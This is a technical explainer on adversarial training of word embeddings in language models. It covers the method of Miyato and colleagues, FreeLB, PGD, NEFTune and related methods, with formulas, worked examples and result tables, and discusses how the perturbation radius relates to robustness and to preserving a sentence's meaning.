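# Adversarial training on word embeddings: how perturbation size affects robustness and sentence meaning

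## Word embeddings, adversarial examples and training against them

Adversarial training on word embeddings aims to make language models give steadier answers. A language model first turns each word of its input into a vector, or list of numbers, called a word embedding. During training, the technique makes small changes to these vectors, chosen to push the model towards a wrong answer, and then adjusts the model so that it still answers correctly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* for classifying texts such as movie reviews and news articles. Researchers have since applied it to BERT, a language model from Google, and to the safety training of large language models. The model learns almost nothing from a tiny change, but a big one can move a sentence's vectors towards a different meaning, for which the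 original answer is wrong.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token has its own row in a table of numbers called the embedding table, and the model looks up a token by reading its row. In the smaller of BERT's two published sizes, each row holds 768 numbers, so the table holds about 23 million, roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters (the numbers set during training).

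A token has the same embedding row wherever it occurs. "Bank" has one embedding whether the sentence is about rivers or money, so the later layers must distinguish the two meanings. BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for which of two input sentences it belongs to, then passes the sum through twelve layers that mix information between tokens. The perturbations in this literature usually apply only to the looked-up row.

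Mathematically, a token is a one-hot vector with 30,000 entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's row. Below, X stands for the embedding rows of all the tokens in one sentence.

### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from books and Wikipedia, mainly by predicting tokens that were hidden in the text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task with labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Every input begins with a special token, and a small new matrix of weights turns that token's final vector into a probability for each label.

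The loss measures how bad the model's answer is. For classification, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training changes the parameters by a small amount in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. Fine-tuning updates all of BERT's parameters, including the embedding table.

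The same calculation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Gradient-based attacks keep the parameters fixed and move the input along this gradient, which increases the loss.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence and raised or lowered every input value by 0.007, according to the sign of the gradient. The network then classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two images look identical, and the change matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

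They explain arithmetically why such a small perturbation is enough. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum changes by 7. No single input changes noticeably, but all the shifts move the sum in the same direction.

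For text, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give the example of a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their program replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's label to positive. Changing a single letter can be enough to fool a character-level model. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, and their classifier's prediction went from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech".

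The panda image needed only one gradient step, but the sentences needed a search because there are no valid values between words. Pixel brightness in an 8-bit file has 256 levels, so you can add a gradient step to an image, round each value to the nearest level, and get another valid image. In one-hot form, "film" is a 1 in one slot and a 0 in 29,999 others. A small step leaves perhaps 0.98 in that slot and tiny fractions elsewhere, which doesn't represent any word. The gradient can still help an attacker choose a change. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, estimate the effect of swapping one character for another by subtracting two entries of the gradient. But a swap is not a small step, so the gradient at the starting point gives only a rough estimate of the loss after the swap.

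A small step is always possible with word embeddings, because the rows of the embedding table are vectors of real numbers and the layers above them will process any vector of the right length. But with 30,000 rows scattered through a space of 768 dimensions, the shifted vector almost never lands on one of them, so it doesn't correspond to any token.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts such altered inputs into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form for images. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, a later method for fine-tuning BERT and similar models, write it for embeddings:

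$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the model, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The perturbation δ is a set of vectors, one per token, that training adds to the sentence's embeddings. Its norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries across all tokens, and the perturbation radius ε is the maximum allowed norm.

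The inner maximum is an attack that holds the model fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which chooses parameters that reduce this worst loss, averaged over the data. Mądry and colleagues valued this form because it defines a guarantee. If the worst loss inside the radius is small enough, no perturbation inside the radius can change the model's answer. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee depends on how close the search for δ comes to it.

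The objective keeps the label y fixed as δ varies, so it assumes that the original label stays correct for every perturbation inside the radius. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a person would ideally label each new point, but that adversarial training instead uses "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

For images, there are decent grounds for assuming that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Changes below the precision of the file carry no information about the subject, and Mądry and colleagues chose their allowed set to stand for pictures that look alike. Anyone who doubts a particular case can look at the picture. For embeddings, Zhu and colleagues keep the norm of δ small "to preserve the semantics" and then "assume the model's prediction should not change after the perturbation". This states their aim without showing that a small norm achieves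 it. Embeddings have no equivalent of file precision, and nobody can read X + δ and say whether it is still a positive review. The assumption can fail when one real word replaces another. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a model should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie".

### One gradient step on the embeddings

Miyato and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with a single step. Very close to X the loss is nearly a straight slope, so a perturbation r changes it by about g · r, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Among all vectors of length ε, the one that makes this product largest points the same way as g:

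$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Dividing g by ‖g‖ leaves only its direction, and ε sets the length of r. (The original formula has a minus sign because its g is the gradient of the log-probability, which falls as the loss rises.) The model then trains on the sum of two losses, one on the clean sentence and one on the sentence with r added, both with the true label.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restate the formula for each word, showing that the words of a sentence share a total perturbation of length ε. Word t moves by εg⁽ᵗ⁾/‖g‖, where g⁽ᵗ⁾ is its own part of the gradient g. If the gradient parts of a three-word sentence have lengths 3, 4 and 12, the whole gradient has length 13. With ε = 1, the words then move by 0.23, 0.31 and 0.92, so the word that most affects the loss moves the furthest.

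This version needs labels. The virtual variant does without them by putting the model's own prediction on the clean sentence in place of the true label. It looks for the perturbation that shifts the predicted probabilities furthest, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$r_{\text{v}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\mid X)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid X+r)\,\big]$$

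At r = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives no direction for the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues therefore move the embeddings by a small random vector first, take the gradient at that point, and scale it to length ε as before. Training then penalises the divergence this perturbation causes. Because the method doesn't use labels, it can also train on unlabelled text, and the IMDB movie review dataset has 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well as 25,000 labelled ones. The assumption is also slightly different, namely that the prediction should stay the same near each sentence, whether or not it was right to begin with. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general method and reports that it takes no more than three times the computation of ordinary training.

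The 2016 experiments used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word after another, with embeddings rescaled so that the network could not drown out the perturbation by making them larger. These were the error rates on unaltered test texts:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
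| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short review snippets) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, adversarial training led to about 295 fewer mistakes than ordinary training. Virtual adversarial training lowered accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, which has few labelled snippets and millions of unlabelled ones. The authors suggest this was probably because the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the ordinary loss, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

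Random perturbations reduced IMDB error less than adversarial ones did, to only 7.20%, or 6.78% with the unlabelled reviews added. Much of the gap is due to the high dimension of the embeddings. An average IMDB review has 239 words, and at 256 numbers per word its embeddings have about 61,000 entries. In a space that large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so to a first approximation a random vector typically changes the loss about 1/250 as much as a gradient step of the same length.

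Adversarial training also changed which words were close together in the embedding table. Under ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words fit the same places in a sentence. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth, so a small perturbation of "good" was less likely to end up near its opposite. This gives some support to the assumption that perturbations preserve the label, but the ranking comes from the table after training, and the perturbations begin before then.

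### Two aims

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, of keeping it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. They did not offer it as a defense against attacks, reasoning that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker who can only type has no access to the embedding layer.

Adversarial training can aim to improve clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test sentences, or resistance to attack. Resistance is measured by accuracy under attack, the share of test sentences that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter them. Writers often conflate the two aims, partly because a single experiment can serve both. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to lower clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger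 network, while error on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On larger images, clean accuracy can fall. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections, and contrast them with the gains reported for language models, which were the focus of their own work.

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured both aims on news articles, with Miyato's method adapted to character embeddings:

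| Training | Clean error | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Real altered text (HotFlip) | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed embeddings improved both measures, but the attack still succeeded seven times out of eight. Training on altered text did better, though the comparison favours it because the test attack was a stronger version of the one used to generate the training text.

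The usual test for word-level models such as BERT is a word-substitution attack, which swaps words for supposed synonyms until the model's answer changes. TextFooler, a program by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the prediction. It then tries up to 50 close neighbours for each, taken from an embedding table built for finding synonyms, and keeps those that fit the grammar and maintain a high computed similarity score. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

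*S-GBT* (2026) defines a model as robust on a sentence only if its answer holds for every combination of allowed word swaps. If twenty words each have eight synonyms, there are about 10¹⁹ combinations. An attack tries a tiny fraction of them, so accuracy under attack can overstate how robust a model is.

It can also understate it if the swaps are bad. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered sentences, and the labels agreed for 92% of movie-review snippets and 85% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge the individual word swaps of four attacks on BERT, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a swap can change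 the meaning of a sentence in a negative review while the review stays negative.

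## How FreeLB finds perturbations and trains on them

FreeLB ("Free Large-Batch" adversarial training) starts from random noise, takes two or three gradient steps, and trains the model at several points along the way. Miyato and colleagues took a single, longer step from the clean sentence. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB mainly on RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer. Researchers still use FreeLB as a baseline seven years later. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), for example, runs it with the original radii and step sizes.

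### The algorithm

FreeLB has three settings of its own: the perturbation radius ε, the step size α and the number of ascent steps K. For each small batch of training sentences, it works like this:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ₀. Each entry is a random number between −ε and ε, divided by √N, where N is the number of entries in the sentence's embeddings (tokens times numbers per token).
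2. Run the model on X + δ, compute the loss against the original label, and work backwards through the network to get two gradients, one for the parameters and one for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, without changing the parameters yet.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α along its own gradient. If it is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
5. Return to step 2 with the new perturbation until K rounds are complete. Then update the parameters once, using the running total.

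Written as a formula, step 4 is

$$\delta_t = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}\right)$$

where g_adv is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation and Π is the projection, the shrinking back to length ε. Repeating this step is projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual way to search for a worst-case perturbation. Every step is exactly α long, even for a sentence whose loss hardly responds to the perturbation.

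The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Each round trains on the perturbation from the round before, so the first round trains on random noise, and the perturbation that the last round produces never gets a training pass. The objective that FreeLB approximately minimises is therefore an average over δ₀ to δ_{K−1}:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t\in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

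The set 𝓘ₜ contains the perturbations that have length at most ε and lie within a distance αt of δ₀. At t = 0 it contains only δ₀, so the first term of the sum is plain training on noisy embeddings. The clean sentence doesn't appear in the sum, whereas Miyato and colleagues always included its loss.

"Large-Batch" is in the name because averaging over K perturbed copies of each sentence resembles training on a batch K times as large. "Free" refers to step 3. The backward pass that finds the perturbation's gradient already does most of the computation needed for the parameter gradient, so keeping both adds almost no computation.

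### A worked example

One task in Zhu and colleagues' experiments is MNLI, in which the model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For this task they used ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 and K = 2. Suppose a pair has 30 tokens. The large version of RoBERTa uses 1,024 numbers per token, so N is 30,720 and √N is about 175.

Each entry of the random start then lies between −0.0011 and 0.0011. Numbers drawn uniformly between −a and a have an average square of a²/3, so the squared entries add up to about ε²/3 for any sentence length. The norm of δ₀ is therefore about ε/√3, or 0.58ε, which is 0.115 here.

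In the first round, the model trains at this distance from the clean sentence. The perturbation then moves 0.1 along the gradient. The random start is almost at right angles to the gradient, so Pythagoras gives the new length:

$$\sqrt{0.115^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.15$$

The perturbation's length is below 0.2, so the projection doesn't change it. In the second round, the model trains on this perturbation and the algorithm takes another step. If the gradient still points the same way, this step increases the length to 0.23, and the projection cuts it to 0.2. Only this last perturbation reaches the nominal radius, and the algorithm discards it.

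MNLI is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. By the same arithmetic, the longest perturbation that the model trains on is between 60% and 88% of ε, depending on the task. For five of the nine, even the discarded perturbation stays inside the radius, so the projection never acts and ε only sets the amount of random noise. On SST-2, which asks whether a snippet of a movie review is positive, the radius is 0.6 and the random start already has a norm of 0.35. One step of 0.1 lengthens it only to 0.36.

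However, a perturbation's length is a poor guide to its effect on the loss. In the MNLI example, if the loss is approximately linear, the 0.1 along the gradient raises it about 150 times as much as the 0.115 of noise typically changes it. Half of the training signal therefore comes from noise that barely affects the loss, and the other half comes from a perturbation whose effective part is half as long as the radius suggests. Comparing FreeLB with another method at the same ε can therefore be misleading.

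### PGD, FreeAT and YOPO

PGD training takes the same kind of steps but trains the model only at the end point, discarding the parameter gradients from the earlier points. Zhu and colleagues argue that FreeLB should generalise better because it trains the model to give steady answers at several distances from each sentence, rather than at one. They cite a theorem that a model whose output stays the same under T transformations of its input can have a generalisation error that is, at best, √T times smaller. T here is at most 2 or 3.

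At the same ε, α and K, PGD trains on larger perturbations than FreeLB does. In the MNLI example, PGD's perturbations are as large as 0.2, while FreeLB's are 0.115 and 0.15. A difference in accuracy between the two methods could therefore come from the averaging or just from the size of the perturbations.

FreeAT, a method that Shafahi and colleagues developed for images, saves computation by updating the parameters after every ascent step. However, each perturbation is then based on a gradient computed before the latest update, so it may no longer be adversarial for the current model. Larger steps make this mismatch worse. FreeLB avoids it by keeping the parameters fixed for all K ascent steps.

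YOPO ("you only propagate once") also updates the parameters once per batch. Between full passes, it makes extra changes to the perturbation that need little compute, because it treats the gradient at the output of the first layer as fixed and recomputes only the part below it. Zhu and colleagues point out that when the first layer is linear, these extra changes all go in the same direction and amount to one longer step. To test YOPO fairly on RoBERTa, they used the network's whole first block as the "first layer".

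Dropout causes a problem similar to stale gradients. During fine-tuning, RoBERTa switches off a random selection of its units, and normally each pass through the network draws a new selection, called a mask. Under FreeLB, each ascent step would then climb the loss of a slightly different network from the one that trains on the result. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to draw one mask per batch and reuse it in all K rounds. They tested this on three of the smaller GLUE tasks, and the table gives median scores over five random seeds:

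| Training | RTE (inference) | CoLA (grammaticality) | MRPC (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.61 | 67.57 | 90.69 |
| FreeLB, new mask each round | 87.14 | 69.31 | 90.93 |
| FreeLB, same mask | 88.13 | 71.12 | 91.42 |
| YOPO, better of two versions | 87.05 | 70.40 | 90.69 |

Reusing the mask accounts for between two fifths and two thirds of FreeLB's gain over ordinary training. But the datasets are small, and on RTE the standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the middle rows could easily change order in another set of runs. The gap between FreeLB and YOPO also seemed to shrink when YOPO took longer steps.

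### Results on clean text

On GLUE's hidden test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The BERT score comes from a single model and includes a rise from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE and a small fall on MRPC. The RoBERTa score with FreeLB comes from an ensemble of seven models per task, so the gain of 0.3 is hard to credit to the training method alone. Zhu and colleagues collected these scores in September 2019, when RoBERTa had already passed the benchmark's human score of 87.1. GLUE scores at this level no longer distinguish good models from bad ones, but they are still relevant to whether small perturbations help.

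The development sets, the data meant for tuning, give a cleaner comparison because each score is a median over five seeds of a single model. FreeLB beat PGD and FreeAT on all eight tasks reported, though sometimes narrowly. On QQP, a task of identifying duplicate questions, it scored 92.60 and the others scored 92.49 and 92.48. All three methods used the same step size and number of steps, which is fair in one sense but means nobody tuned PGD or FreeAT separately. One PGD run in five failed to converge on STS-B (sentence similarity), as did one FreeAT run in five on RTE.

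Other gains were similar in size. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the harder portion of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, from 64.44% to 65.36%. With ALBERT, another relative of BERT, the CoLA score rose from 71.4 to 73.1, but the MNLI score rose only from 90.8 to 90.9. In these experiments, FreeLB helped most on tasks with little training data, which fits the idea that it works by reducing overfitting.

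### Robustness near each example

Zhu and colleagues also report "robustness", by which they mean how far the loss can rise when someone perturbs the embeddings of an example:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\varepsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big) - L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)$$

They searched for this maximum with 2,000 PGD steps per example, far more than the two or three of training. In a check, searches from 100 random starting points ended at almost the same value, so the search probably came close to the true maximum. They kept only examples that all the models classified correctly. For each one they began with a radius slightly above the one used in training and reduced it until a reference model gave the right answer everywhere they searched. With the FreeLB model as the reference, the median increases were:

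| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.00051 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| CoLA | 0.00061 | 0.01282 | 0.00014 |
| MRPC | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |

Choosing the radius this way favours the reference model, so they repeated the comparison with the PGD model as the reference, and FreeLB still had the smallest medians.

An increase of 0.0005 in the loss multiplies the probability of the correct label by 0.9995, so on a typical RTE example even the model with ordinary training hardly reacts to the worst perturbation of about the training size. The standard deviations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than most of the medians, which means that a minority of examples react strongly. For those examples, the choice of reference makes a large difference. On RTE, the standard deviation for FreeLB was 0.16 with its own radii and 1.1 with the radii from PGD. The experiment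 therefore supports a claim about typical examples, but not about the fragile ones an attacker would look for.

A flatter loss did not always come with better accuracy. On MRPC, the FreeLB model in this experiment scored 91.17, while the ordinary model scored 91.67.

Zhu and colleagues did not test FreeLB against text attacks, and they measured robustness only on vectors that correspond to no sentence. They call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text because it can move embeddings in ways that no edit can. This holds only if the allowed region also contains the embeddings of the edited text. If a synonym's embedding lies outside the radius, a model can be robust to every perturbation within the radius and still fail when someone swaps in the synonym.

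*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) compares training methods on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, under three text attacks. FreeLB had the best clean accuracy of the methods compared, at 88.79%, against 86.24% for PGD and 86.93% for ordinary fine-tuning. Under attack, PGD kept 33% to 40% accuracy depending on the attack, FreeLB 28% to 32%, and ordinary fine-tuning 21% to 26%. These results are consistent with FreeLB's smaller perturbations being good for accuracy and PGD's larger ones for resistance, but they come from one dataset, and the two methods differ in more than perturbation size. A later variant, FreeLB++, deliberately enlarges FreeLB's perturbations.

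### How much the gradient direction adds

Every FreeLB perturbation contains random noise, so some of the method's benefit might not require a gradient. In Sato and colleagues' control for the one-step method on IMDB, the error rate was 7.05% with no perturbation, 6.74% with random noise and 6.12% with adversarial perturbations, so noise alone accounted for a third of the improvement. On a second task, finding grammatical errors in learners' English, the score rose from 39.21 to 39.90 with noise and to 42.28 with adversarial perturbations, so noise accounted for less than a quarter. In Miyato and colleagues' own control, it accounted for about a sixth.

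Sato and colleagues describe a control that replaces each word's perturbation with a random vector of length 1. Taken literally, the random perturbation has a total length of about 15 for an average IMDB review, against 5 for the adversarial one, so the two are not perfectly matched. Even so, the random perturbation helped less.

These were LSTMs. For RoBERTa the answer is less clear. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the ascent steps altogether. Their method, R3F, adds random noise z to the embeddings and penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without it:

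$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f_\theta(X)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(X+z)\big)$$

KL_S is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is virtual adversarial training without the search for an adversarial direction. They report that R3F matches or exceeds FreeLB, for example with 71.2 against 71.1 on CoLA, though it scored 92.4 against 92.6 on QQP. But these R3F figures are the best of ten runs, while the FreeLB figures are medians of five runs published by Zhu and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that noise with a consistency penalty gets close to FreeLB, but not which method is better.

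*Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) argues that random noise is in principle a better choice than worst-case perturbations, because it more closely resembles the errors in real data.

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known result for random noise, fine-tuned large language models to follow instructions, with random noise added to the embeddings as the only change. It took its scaling rule from FreeLB. The noise is in effect FreeLB's random start on its own, with a scale of 5, 10 or 15 in place of ε, although lengths in different models' embedding spaces are not directly comparable. Adding noise while fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction set raised its AlpacaEval score from 29.79% to 64.69%. This score is the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

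Part of this jump comes from length. The average answer grew from 375 characters to 1,062, and the judge tends to prefer long answers. When Jain and colleagues asked an Alpaca-trained LLaMA-1 for long and comprehensive answers, its score rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 62% when it was trained with noise. They also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Leaving out ties, they preferred the noise-trained model 75% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 93% of the time on the same pairs. The improvement is real but smaller than the jump in score suggests. They think noise keeps the model from copying the wording and length of its training answers, and the noise-trained model did reproduce fewer of them word for word.

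They also checked whether the noise turned any token into another, by finding the row of the embedding table nearest to each token's noised embedding. At the scales used in training, this never happened in 5,200 sampled texts. But a random direction rarely leads towards another word, so the result doesn't carry over to gradient steps of the same length.

*NEFTune* compared its method directly with FreeLB only once, using LLaMA-1-7B and another instruction dataset, with ChatGPT as the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.30, FreeLB 63.48 after tuning its settings, and NEFTune 67.45. In this case, the model did better with random noise alone than with FreeLB's gradient steps. *SymNoise* (2023) then raised the Alpaca score to 69.04% with another random scheme, which uses each noise vector together with its opposite.

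More recent evidence points both ways. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, fine-tuned small and mid-sized language models to answer questions, with only 200 training examples each and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. These are the scores on clean questions:

| Task and model | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages), LLaMA-3.2-1B | 58.92 | 59.72 | 57.00 |
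| SQuAD, Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.00 | 58.12 | 53.92 |
| TweetQA (tweets), LLaMA-2-7B | 68.09 | 69.34 | 76.57 |

FreeLB scored lower than random noise in two comparisons and seven points higher in the third. It also overtook NEFTune, which uses random noise, on Qwen when the test questions contained typing errors, by 49.32 to 47.92. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient-based perturbations had a more consistent advantage in classifiers. Their one-step method beat both ordinary training and NEFTune by 3 to 8 points on bank customers' questions containing one edit, such as a missing word. This is evidence against the argument that random noise better prepares models for everyday errors.

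So far, the gradient direction helps when a model has to pick one label from a fixed set, but the gain is unreliable when it has to write an answer. A likely reason is that a wrong label is a single, well-defined failure that the gradient can be used to target, while much of what NEFTune improves is style and detail, which have no obvious connection to a worst-case direction. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

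### What it costs

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so Aghajanyan and colleagues count it as two forward passes. By this count, a training step takes 3 forward passes in ordinary training, 4 in R3F, and 3 + 3S in FreeLB, where S is the number of ascent steps. FreeLB's algorithm doesn't use its last ascent step, so a run with K rounds has K − 1 useful steps and takes 3K forward passes, or K times as much computation as ordinary training. PGD training with K steps needs one more forward and backward pass than FreeLB, to train on its final perturbation. FreeLB is therefore "free" only in comparison with PGD, and Zhu and colleagues describe its overhead over ordinary training as significant.

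Cohen and colleagues' one-step method doubles the number of passes, but on one current GPU it lengthened each training step by only 27% to 40%. Teams with small budgets often settle for one step. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), an entry in a competition on detecting hate speech in Bengali, used a single-step perturbation because it took half the training time of PGD in early trials.

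Training can also use real rewording instead of perturbations. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained models to judge whether a syllogism is valid regardless of whether its conclusion sounds plausible. In one part of the competition, the model also had to pick out the relevant premises from among distractors. For that part, they tried FreeLB and, separately, a consistency loss that trains the model to make similar predictions for a plainly worded syllogism and a more elaborate version of it. Both systems scored 57.53.

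The score exaggerates small differences. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula as performance divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures how much plausibility affects the model's accuracy. Both systems had an accuracy of 99.47% and a CE of 1.06, which was enough to cut their scores by over 40 points. That accuracy is consistent with one mistake in about 190 test items. The closest system without FreeLB had an accuracy of 97.89%, or about four mistakes, and scored 45.03. FreeLB's apparent contribution of 12 points therefore depends on about three syllogisms, as does its tie with the consistency loss.

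Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model because it required too much computation. The larger model scored a perfect 100 with the consistency loss, but they did not train a large model with FreeLB for comparison.

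## What the size of a perturbation means in embedding space

Miyato and colleagues used a perturbation radius ε of 5 on movie reviews, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.2 for MNLI. These two values are not on the same scale, because how much change ε allows depends on the norm, the length of the sentence and the size of the model's embeddings.

### One limit for the sentence or one for each word

FreeLB's norm, known as the Frobenius norm, covers the whole sentence at once. If δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the part added to token t, then

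$$\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \|\delta^{(t)}\|^2$$

All n tokens therefore share one budget. With ε = 0.15 and 20 tokens, an even split moves each token by 0.15/√20, or about 0.034. But one token can move by the full 0.15 if the others stay where they are, and gradient steps make larger changes to the tokens that most affect the loss.

*InfoBERT* (2020), another method for making BERT-like models more robust, limits each word's perturbation separately. It defines an adversarial sentence as one in which every word's embedding lies within a Euclidean distance ε of the original word's. If ε is 0.15, every word in a 20-word sentence can move by 0.15 at once, for a total perturbation of 0.15 × √20, or 0.67. For a text of 500 words, the total can reach 3.4. Closeness alone isn't enough to meet the definition, which also requires that a person would give both sentences the same label.

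A third choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each number in the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for the panda image, and Cohen and colleagues used it for BERT-base, with ε = 0.0001. A token has 768 numbers, so if each shifts by 0.0001, the token moves by 0.0001 × √768, or 0.0028, and a sentence of 20 tokens moves by 0.012. For a sentence of that length, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0001 therefore allows slightly more movement than a whole-sentence radius of 0.01.

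The norm also affects which tokens move. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a worst-case step shifts every coordinate by the full ε, so every token moves equally far, even if it has little influence on the prediction. Cohen and colleagues justify their choice of norm by comparing the embeddings of clean and noisy sentences. The differences fell in a narrow range around zero, with no extreme values. This fits a norm that spreads small changes across all coordinates, but it is weak evidence about individual tokens, because a typo changes only the embeddings looked up for the tokens it alters.

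### Sentence length

Sato and colleagues used ε = 5 for ordinary adversarial training on all their datasets, although the texts differ greatly in length. Here ε is the L2 norm of the perturbation to the whole text, so spreading it evenly over n words gives each word a perturbation of size ε/√n. That is 1.12 for a Rotten Tomatoes snippet of average length (20 words) and 0.32 for an average IMDB review (239 words).

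Word-substitution attacks scale differently, because an attacker usually changes more words in a longer text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) bounds how far such changes can move the embeddings. Replacing one token swaps its one-hot vector for another at distance √2, so replacing k tokens changes the one-hot form of the text by at most √(2k). Multiplying by the embedding table stretches this distance by at most a fixed factor, so the embeddings move by at most a constant times √k.

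TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews, or 14 words in an average review. If each swap moves an embedding by a distance of 1, the whole review moves by √14, or about 3.7. A review four times as long, with four times as many swaps, moves twice as far. A whole-text radius that covers the attack on short reviews is therefore too small for long ones, but a per-word radius covers both.

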